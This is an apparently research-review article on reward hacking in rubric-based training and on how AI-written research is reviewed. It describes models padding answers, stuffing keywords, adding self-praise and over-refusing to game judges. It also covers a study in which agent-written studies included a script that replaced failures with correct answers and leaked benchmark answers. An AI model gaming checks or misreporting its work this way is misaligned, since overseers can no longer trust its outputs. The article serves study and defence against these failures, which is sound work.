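Across the four training runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues had one language model explain each error and another sort the explanations. Almost all fell into three groups of similar size:

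- In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. For example, it might pass an answer that gives a dose when the criterion requires both a dose and a daily maximum.
- In 35%, the judge treated something implied as if the answer had stated it. Advice to "be careful" might count as a warning about bleeding.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

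The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. Better instructions alone are unlikely to prevent these errors, because the grading prompt already told both judges to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it.

That prompt also made an exception for criteria that introduced a list with "such as", "for example" or "including", where an answer needed only one item from the list. So if a rubric writer wants both risks mentioned but writes "covers the main risks, including bleeding and kidney damage", an answer can pass by mentioning only one.

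### A warning signal that needs no judge

Asking three leading models to regrade every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap, in the probabilities that the trained model itself gives to words. They show the model the rubric and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then measure how probable the model finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it:

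gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the model's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing when it can see one.

This works because even a small model can follow a rubric it has been shown. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the medical rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with the weak judge raised the score without the rubric only to 0.38, so the answers written with the rubric in view remained a good target throughout.

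Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, both stopped improving partway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. In a test with three model sizes, stopping where the gap peaked left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the training judge's peak.

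However, the signal measures only how well the model has learned the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the answers were getting worse in ways the rubric did not cover.

### Why rewarding mentions invites padding

Those losses appeared when the panel compared answers without the rubric. For the medical model trained with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

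| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. Credit for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose fastest, from 26% to 60% of the amount available. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

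When a rubric gives nearly all its weight to mentioning things, adding a sentence can earn points and rarely loses any. Suppose each extra sentence has a 10% chance of earning a 2-point criterion and a 5% chance of containing a false claim. Without a penalty, each sentence adds 0.2 points on average, which rewards the model for continuing to write. A 4-point penalty for the first error exactly cancels that gain. But the penalty applies only once, so after the first error the rubric gives the model no incentive to avoid another.

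In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, answers that met more of the "contains" criteria made more false claims, but the proportion of their claims that were false was no higher. The longer answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether changing the weights would prevent the additional errors.

The preference for the original model also depends on how the researchers asked for ratings. They told the panel to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it penalizes what the training encouraged. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own prompts. So there is good evidence that training harmed the answers, but the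 size of the harm is less certain.

Besides padding, Shan and Shao describe two ways that models satisfy a rubric's wording. Some refuse valid requests to score well on safety, and others repeat a criterion's keywords without doing the work, for instance by writing "I have ensured safety". *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes total scores that rise while scores on the rubric's separate dimensions diverge. It proposes balancing the dimensions and adding a second reward for the answer as a whole. Laboratories should log each dimension separately, because the total alone would not reveal this problem.

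### Better judges and simpler criteria

The most direct way to reduce judging errors is to use a stronger judge. In the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge sharply cut exploitation and reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Some loss remained because the judge could not reward or punish anything outside the rubric. Cost is also an obstacle. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the price of their stronger judge at about 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini, and they still used GPT-4o-mini to score every training answer.

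The number of false passes is a better guide to choosing a judge than overall agreement. Mahmoud and colleagues tested one candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, that wrongly failed only 1% of medical criteria but wrongly passed 37%. Training pushes a model towards whatever the judge wrongly passes, so a judge that is too strict is usually safer than one that is too generous.

Simpler criteria are easier to judge. "Gives the usual dose and the daily maximum" can become two criteria, each with its own verdict. This should remove many of the multi-part errors, which were the largest group, though none of these studies measures the effect of splitting criteria on its own. Each criterion should also state the fact that the judge needs. To apply "States the correct daily maximum", the judge has to know the figure, but if the criterion includes it, the judge only has to compare. Splitting can create many small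 rewards for mentioning things, so the new criteria should share the weight of the old one.

A program can check the parts of a task that have clear pass/fail criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a system called StitchCUDA that pairs rubric scores with tests that run the code, so code that looks good to the judge but doesn't work gets no credit.

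### Penalties and vetoes

Penalties address omissions directly, but a model can offset an ordinary penalty by earning points elsewhere. A veto prevents this by setting the whole reward to zero. In the ibuprofen example, the padded answer would score 0 instead of 0.71.

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches while training a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. The model scored 82.9 on InfoBench, an instruction-following test, with vetoes for the exploits found during training, and 80.8 when the same rules counted only towards the average. The difference is modest, but the veto version also did better on the two other benchmarks.

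A mistaken rule does much more harm as a veto than as a penalty, because a veto removes a good answer's entire reward. If the judge wrongly sees a factual error in 10% of correct answers, a 4-point penalty out of 14 lowers their average reward by 0.03, while a veto lowers it by 0.10 for answers that are otherwise perfect. Vetoes therefore suit clear violations, such as answering in the wrong language, better than faults that are hard to recognise.

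General warnings against gaming also help for a while. When Li and colleagues added two such criteria to every rubric, the model's win rate against reference answers from GPT-4.1 began to decline at around training step 220, instead of around step 100 with the ordinary rubric.

### Changing which criteria count

Rubric Dropout leaves the rubric unchanged but ignores a random part of it at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score only when that criterion is kept, while a better answer usually scores well whichever criteria remain.

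Yang and colleagues explain this by the noise that dropout adds to an answer's lead over its rivals. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead has a standard deviation of 2 points and the second only 1, so the broad improvement gives training a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

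They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the answers every 20 steps. With the full rubric, Sonnet's score for the largest model in medicine peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. Late in training, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score from Sonnet from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping between 30% and 50% of the criteria worked best. At 60%, the medical model did worse than with the full rubric, probably because too few criteria remained to cover what makes an answer good.

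Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 22 without it. Stopping training near the peak mattered more than dropout. The best science score without dropout was 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a laboratory that can't check scores often enough to find the peak.

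Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues also tested Block Dropout, which groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. Block Dropout gave better checked scores than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at every model size.

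Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a model's answers lowered the late medical score to 27.0%, below the score from training with no remedy. This may be because it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the model was learning to game.

Dropout also can't add a missing penalty, and it may remove an existing one. In any step that drops the 4-point penalty from the ibuprofen rubric, the padded answer wins 1.0 to 0.8. Exempting penalties from dropout would make sense.

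### Attacking the rubric before training

A laboratory can check a rubric for loopholes before a model exploits them. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *ImpossibleRubrics* why rubrics written by language models need this check. They asked eleven recent models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. An attacking model then wrote a dishonest answer tailored to each rubric. A rubric failed if the dishonest answer scored at least as high as an honest one.

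One task was to give a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The evidence included no trials of prevention, so the honest answer was that nobody could calculate the figure. One Claude model's rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of 0.0%. The attacker gave that number and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics failed, and stronger models' rubrics generally failed less often. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, adding an instruction to reward faithful use of evidence still left 22% to 49% of the rubrics from three leading models open to attack. When rubrics spelled out which claims the evidence allowed, none failed on these 45 tasks, though with so few tasks the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

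The failure rates depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. With the same 45 rubrics and attacks, the rate was 33% when Claude Opus 5 was the judge and 76% when GPT-5.6 Sol was. The study is good evidence that such failures happen, but it does not establish exactly how often.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricArmor, a system that uses this kind of attack to repair rubrics. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad. In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious, and another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria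 still work. It runs for up to seven rounds but stops early when several in a row produce no accepted revision.

The researchers measured a rubric's quality by how often it scored the better of two answers higher. Rubrics that a model wrote directly were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% after the attacks and repairs. The best competing method reached 74.0%. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from better criteria, not longer rubrics.

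Writing out the bad answers was essential. Accuracy reached 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but were not meant to be bad. A person drafting a rubric by hand can also write out a bad answer that passes it.

The repaired rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons when the researchers trained small models on them. Those comparisons measured the final models, not how exploitation developed during training, so they are only indirect evidence that the repairs prevent exploitation. The method takes many model calls per rubric, and mistakes by the judge that confirms faults can end up in the revised rubric.

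### Updating the rubric during training

No one can anticipate every trick, so some methods revise the rubric as the model changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from the current model with those from a reference model and draws new criteria from the differences. It reports improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies the idea to models that search for evidence and write long reports. A rubric written in advance, without searching, may omit facts that the model later finds. DR Tulu also adds rules that penalize new exploits as they appear.

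CARE compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that two other models have approved. It uses the highest-scoring answer because a model that games the rubric will score well. If the judge finds an exploit, it rewrites the exploited criterion or adds a veto rule. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

In one case, a user asked for a script for a sports broadcast. The rubric required only "a script", and the model returned Python code. CARE added a rule that the script had to be for a broadcast. In another case, the rubric asked for detailed examples and specific studies on how music affects plants, but an answer could pass without naming any studies. The revised criterion required at least two named studies. A model could still invent two studies, so the judge would need a way to check that they exist.

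CARE's decisions about exploits agreed with a stronger model's 95.2% of the time when it had a reference answer and 65.3% of the time when it did not. Training on rubrics repaired without a reference answer gave a lower InfoBench score (77.4) than training on the unrepaired rubrics (81.2). Of the methods compared, only CARE had a win rate against GPT-4.1's answers that kept rising through all 300 training steps, reaching 47%. It is unknown how CARE would behave in longer training or on tasks where nobody can supply a trustworthy reference answer.

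Changing the rubric also changes what the score means. A reward of 0.8 under a stricter rubric may represent a better answer than 0.9 under the old one. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a fixed set of criteria alongside a set that can change. Its instructions forbid criteria that reward the same thing twice, and warn that drastic changes can destabilise a model that is learning well. Shan and Shao propose regularly rescoring a fixed collection of answers to check whether the judge still ranks them in the same order. They have not tested this precaution, but it takes little effort.

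### Finding biases that nobody wrote into the rubric

A judge can reward features that no criterion mentions. LLM judges are known to favour longer answers, flattery and self-praise, but in ordinary training these biases are mixed together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each bias gave answers a bonus of 0.5 for one feature, which was certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a fixed format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on two sets of tasks.

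The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally started sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature the bias favored. Blessings were slightly more common in good medical answers, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. In the same tasks, self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the model didn't begin exploiting it until step 460. Once exploitation began, the share of answers with the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. After training with the self-praise bias, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the planted bias.

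The results suggest that a short trial run is not enough to show that a judge is free of exploitable biases. If a judge favors a feature that good answers rarely have, the feature may stay rare for hundreds of training steps and then quickly become common in the model's answers.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in the training logs. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed and narrows down when the change began. It could not see the planted bonus or the score without that bonus. The agent found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six. Because all six runs contained exploitation, the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run had only one planted bias,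 whereas a real judge may have several.

### A procedure for drafting, attacking and stopping

A laboratory can begin by collecting good and bad answers to a few dozen typical prompts. From these it writes criteria that each check one fact or requirement and include the information needed to judge it. It merges criteria that reward the same thing, then lists faults that would make an otherwise complete answer worse, such as false claims, irrelevant material and unsupported certainty. Each penalty should be larger than what an answer could gain from the fault. Penalties for overclaiming should cover unsupported denials as well as unsupported affirmations. In an early version of their benchmark, Qin and colleagues accepted a confident "no" to a question about vitamin D and mortality, although the evidence supported neither a yes nor a no.

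Next, a strong model gets the rubric and tries to write bad answers that earn full marks. The attacks should include padding, repeated keywords, self-praise and confident answers to questions the evidence can't settle. An expert confirms that each successful answer is bad, and the laboratory revises the rubric until that answer scores below a good one. It also rescores the earlier good answers to make sure the revision hasn't lowered their marks. It is reasonable to stop after three rounds without a new exploit, though only for the kinds of attack the laboratory has tried.

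To choose the training judge, experts grade a few hundred criteria, and the laboratory counts how often each candidate judge passes a criterion that the experts failed. The laboratory also sets aside about 300 prompts that training never uses. Every 25 steps, a stronger judge grades the model's answers to these prompts with the rubric, then compares them with the original model's answers without using the rubric. This is affordable even if the stronger judge costs 20 times as much per answer. If training scores 16 answers to each of 96 prompts per step, it grades 38,400 answers in 25 steps. Having the stronger judge grade 300 more adds about 16% to the grading cost, and the comparison without the rubric adds roughly the same amount.

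If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's score stays flat, the training judge is probably making errors, and the laboratory needs a better judge or simpler criteria. If the stronger judge's score also rises but the original model starts to win comparisons judged without the rubric, the rubric is missing something and needs new penalties. In both cases, the laboratory should stop training once the problem has lasted two or three checks, since a single bad result may be noise. It can then return to the best saved version and test it on new prompts to remove the bias from selecting it.

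## Judging research that has no score

A rubric works when someone can list in advance what a good answer contains, which nobody can do for a new research question, an original argument, or an assessment of whether a model is safe to release. Suppose the lab in the training example wants to know whether its confirmed 53-minute recipe will also help a model a hundred times larger. A full trial would occupy its cluster for weeks, so people have to decide based on a written case.

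### The argument that checking is easier than doing

Leike's plan to automate alignment research depends on research being easier to check than to produce. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay about OpenAI's plans, Leike points out that checking is easier than producing in many fields. For example, spectators can tell which football team is winning though few of them could play at that level, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build.

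The example closest to research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews together take about 12. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the conference's experiments as evidence that reviewing is unreliable, because a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

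The two figures are consistent. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, committees that decided at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, each committee accepts some papers that the other rejects, and these make up 11.5% of all papers and 46% of that committee's acceptances. The committees therefore agree clearly more often than they would by chance, but an acceptance is fairly weak evidence about any one paper. Agreement also doesn't prove that either committee was right.

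Leike acknowledges two exceptions. A reviewer may miss a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden, such as a backdoor planted in a model through the choice of random numbers during training. Evaluation may also lose its advantage when the reviewer can't test anything. For example, judging a program without running it could be harder than rewriting it from scratch. This second exception covers much of the research discussed here, since a fuzzy task often leaves the reviewer with nothing to run.

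Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people could not convince each other that a solution was correct either. That is true, but it only means human research would have the same problem.

### Why agents' errors might escape review

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next is safe. The plan's final product is a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents are not sabotaging the work. They give four reasons why reviewers would be more likely to miss an agent's error than a person's.

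Training agents on human approval creates optimisation pressure. Suppose an agent's reports contain 20 errors and reviewers would catch 15 of them. Training removes those 15, so the reviewers approve everything, including the five errors they can't see. The training has still removed three-quarters of the errors. Training does harm if it also teaches the agent to make new errors that reviewers miss, as happened when models were trained against weak rubric judges.

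Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A program can check for this kind of mistake once somebody has noticed it, so the concern applies mainly to kinds of mistake that nobody has seen yet.

Some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of a newsletter about AI in science, describes an existing case in mathematics, where mathematicians are organising to extract a readable proof from a formally verified certificate that nobody yet understands. They can trust the result because a proof checker has accepted it, but no such checker exists for a safety argument. This concern applies to systems well beyond today's, and current experiments can't test it.

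The last reason is that agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If half of each paper's risk comes from one shared assumption about how models behave, the chance is at least 10%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Iyengar found that many wrong answers got past most of eight LLM judges, which suggests that agents share many more of their mistakes. This seems the strongest of the four reasons, because the conclusion drawn from all ten papers can be overconfident even if each paper states its own uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues also mention volume, since reviewers with more papers to read will read each one less carefully.

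Science has recovered from bad judgement before. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether until experiments and a better theory made them give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this kind of recovery, because an overconfident assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their argument is good for the final assessment but weaker for the work leading up to it, where Anthropic's agents could test a correction to a measurable failure in half an hour. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many errors in current models' research are easy to catch. Their warning is about harder tasks, and they do not estimate how often errors in those would be missed.

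### Judging the process as well as the output

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a paper, and evaluating the process that produced it, which includes the AI system and how its developers trained it. A reviewer who can't tell whether an argument is right may still know that its author has been careful and honest on a thousand questions with known answers.

The two kinds of evidence are useful for different work. People can judge the output directly when the only question is whether a number improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they can ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts anything new. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, can't be checked by experiment or proof, and people have a poor record of settling such questions by thinking about them. AI might help reviewers, but Carlsmith doubts that it could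 enable ordinary crowdworkers to evaluate new work in string theory.

Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to study how AI systems behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks people can't. This works only if the systems don't deliberately behave well just on the tasks people can check.

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that nobody can measure how well good performance on gradable tasks carries over to tasks that nobody can grade. An agent trained to predict the results of honesty tests may learn a lot about those tests, including their flaws, but little about honesty. They suggest studying the problem on tasks that experts can grade but other people can't. If a review method brings non-experts close to the experts' verdicts, that is some evidence that it would also help experts with questions beyond their own ability.

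*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, disputes an assumption behind many of these plans. Some forecasters expect alignment research to speed up as AI becomes more capable, with most of the work happening in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the main barriers are structural and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. If so, a laboratory that waits for smarter agents before deciding how to use and check their work will start too late. The paper also makes the stronger claim that intelligence is not the main constraint. Recent experiments with well-funded agents give some evidence on this claim.

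### Experts grading answers to their own questions

Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation, using the central questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble what it expects. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and web access. The original researchers then graded its paper as if it were a conference submission.

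The method has advantages over ordinary peer review because the agent can't look up the answer and the graders have spent months on the same question. They scored the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering almost without help, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines, but their judgement was poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which its grader called "a huge leap". Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

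These failures count against the position paper's strongest claim, since the agents had time and money left and still chose badly. But each evaluation took days of work from scarce experts, so the team could study only two papers, a limit that better agents would not have removed.

The agents' own reviewers judged the research better than the agents did. Each agent could send its draft to a copy of the model that saw only that text, and over fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, such as that the examples were hand-picked. But it listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

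This seems to support Leike, because the faults were easier to find than to fix, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The team saw nearly all the same failures when it repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, though newer models may do better. A stronger test would give a human researcher the same six days and hide from the graders who wrote which paper.

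### Judging a proposal before the experiment

An evaluator that could reject bad ideas early would save far more effort than one that only reads finished papers. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. It selected 1,099 of 35,209 submissions to ICLR, another machine learning conference, on which reviewers had largely agreed about the soundness of the method. Twelve models were given each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, without the results, and judged whether the plan was sound.

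Of the proposals, 641 were sound by the reviewers' scores and 458 were flawed, so approving all of them would be right 58% of the time. The last column of the table applies each approval rate to this mix of sound and flawed proposals.

| Evaluator | Flawed proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% | 63% |
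| Average model, strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 35.4% | 74.6% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 27.8% | 66.4% | 77% |

With an ordinary prompt, the average model's approval was only weak evidence that a proposal was good. A strict prompt, which told models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, prevented most false approvals but also rejected nearly two-thirds of the good proposals. The gap between the approval rates for good and bad proposals was 18 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the average model approved fewer proposals without getting better at telling good from bad. Results varied widely between models. The strict prompt made Claude Opus 4.6 more accurate but led GPT-5.4 to reject every proposal.

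The conference reviewers had seen the results as well as the plans, which may have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound, so the models' optimism does not come only from the original labels. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, and the study doesn't measure how well people would do against the same labels.

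### Reading the paper and running the code

A finished paper gives the evaluator more to work with, but only if the code and data come with it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ResearchArena, a simple set-up in which three agents wrote 117 computer science papers. The Stanford tool, which read only the papers, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.34 for a sample of papers rejected by ICLR and 5.59 for a sample of accepted ones.

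The tool's scores barely separated accepted human papers from rejected ones, so they are weak evidence of near-human quality. If the scores follow bell curves with the reported spreads, an accepted paper outscores a rejected one only about 60% of the time. Human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52 points between the two groups, but this comparison favours the human reviewers because their scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted.

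When the three agents reviewed the same papers with access to the code and logs, average scores fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Some of that drop may come from the change of reviewer, because the agents never scored the papers without the code. The researchers' own comparison of each paper with its files is better evidence:

| Agent | Paper does not match its files | False or faulty references | Too few experiments |
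|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 82% |

These differences support Carlsmith's point about process. A reader who knows only which agent wrote a paper can estimate how likely its numbers are to match its files. But an agent that is reliable in one respect may not be in another. Codex rarely invented anything, yet two in five of its papers tested too little to support much of a conclusion. Rerunning some of its topics on faster processors didn't help. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current rates of fabrication may be lower.

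The largest comparison of reading studies with rerunning their experiments comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues from November 2026. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly on language models small enough for others to rerun the experiments. The agents reviewed each other's work and founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews at under four cents each.

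The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Their objections were therefore almost no help in telling broken drafts from corrected ones.

Reading the code worked much better. When a credit outage stopped the referees, the agent acting as editor examined the code of three submissions and found within 15 minutes that none of them matched its claims. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study and found leaked benchmark answers. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

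A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. The paper's main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major (49%) and 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%). The referees' ratings were somewhat informative, but only the tests showed which criticisms overturned the conclusion.

Running the code can't fix a misinterpretation of a correct number. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated the lack of significance as proof that no effect existed. Some agents mistook a technical fault for a discovery and plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

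The agents also produced fewer new ideas. In continual learning (teaching a model new tasks without losing old ones), 20% of the agents' 125 studies introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. Major conferences had already selected the human papers, which exaggerates the difference. In a broader comparison, two Gemini models rated the agents' work higher for rigour and slightly lower for novelty than matched human preprints. Those judges read only the text, and small differences in their scores deserve little weight given the preprint's own tests of text-only judging.

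### What planted errors can and cannot show

The evidence so far suggests that AI reviewers are unreliable unless they can run something, but one benchmark shows them improving very quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of public policies, far more than they could check by hand. Their study *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) lists the errors such papers can contain in its CRED codebook and measures how many known errors different models find.

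By February 2026 the best models found about 83% of the errors, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about eighteen months earlier. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, found 99%. The price of finding half the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

Planting an error makes this measurement possible, because the researcher knows what the reviewer should find and can give every new model the same test. But the 99% applies to papers with a single error of a type listed in the codebook. Detection got worse when a paper contained two errors. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely skip.

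Other tests have given much lower figures. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI reviewers detected only about half of the four errors planted in each copy of a paper. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) reports that the economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several models four published theory papers with real errors, and none found a true error without substantial human guidance. The fields, models and instructions differ, so these results don't contradict the 99%, but they mean a laboratory can't assume that rate for its own papers.

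How good an AI reviewer appears depends on how researchers plant the errors. Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But it approved 35% of the proposals with natural flaws. AI reviewers are also weak at noticing missing material. In Litvak's study, all seven errors that no system found had been made by deleting information from the paper.

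False alarms need a separate measurement, which Litvak did not make. When serious errors are rare, most of a checker's flags can be false alarms even if it finds 99% of the errors, just as most accepted candidates can be no better than the baseline when real improvements are rare. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) adds that if a checker flags a real error already in the original paper, an automatic scorer will count it as a false alarm. It also warns that telling a checker to find the error reveals that there is one, which a working reviewer would not know in advance.

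Some faults are impossible to plant convincingly. A researcher can change a sign in an equation and know that the equation is now wrong, but can't make an important question unimportant and be sure that experts would agree.

### Setting up a review

A laboratory can start by refusing to review any paper submitted without its code, data and logs. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that authors submit these with a short list of claims, and that an AI system controlled by the conference rebuilds the experiments and matches each claim to its evidence. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a format that also records failed experiments and abandoned ideas, and leaves experts to judge novelty and significance. Neither is common practice yet. The reviewer should read the code as well as run it, because a script that overwrites failures with correct answers will still run without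 errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI reviewer found that a paper claimed 1,000 random repetitions of a test but had code for only 68 fixed ones.

Reviewers should have different weaknesses. In Litvak's study, pooling the findings of all the systems raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93. Running the same model again helps less. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models each reviewed five papers twice. Their average scores differed by 1.3 points, while repeat reviews by the same model differed by about half a point. A useful combination would be one model that runs the code, a second from another developer that reads the paper, and an expert who judges whether the question matters.

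The expert should write down a verdict before seeing the AI reviews. In an experiment led by Brodeur, teams that used older AI models to check published research gained no measurable advantage over unaided teams and caught fewer major errors. People also check unwelcome results more carefully. Ferman and Finamor (2025) found that job candidates were almost 20% more likely to notice a mistake in their code when it produced an unexpected result. Setting the amount of checking for each paper before anyone sees its conclusion would reduce this bias.

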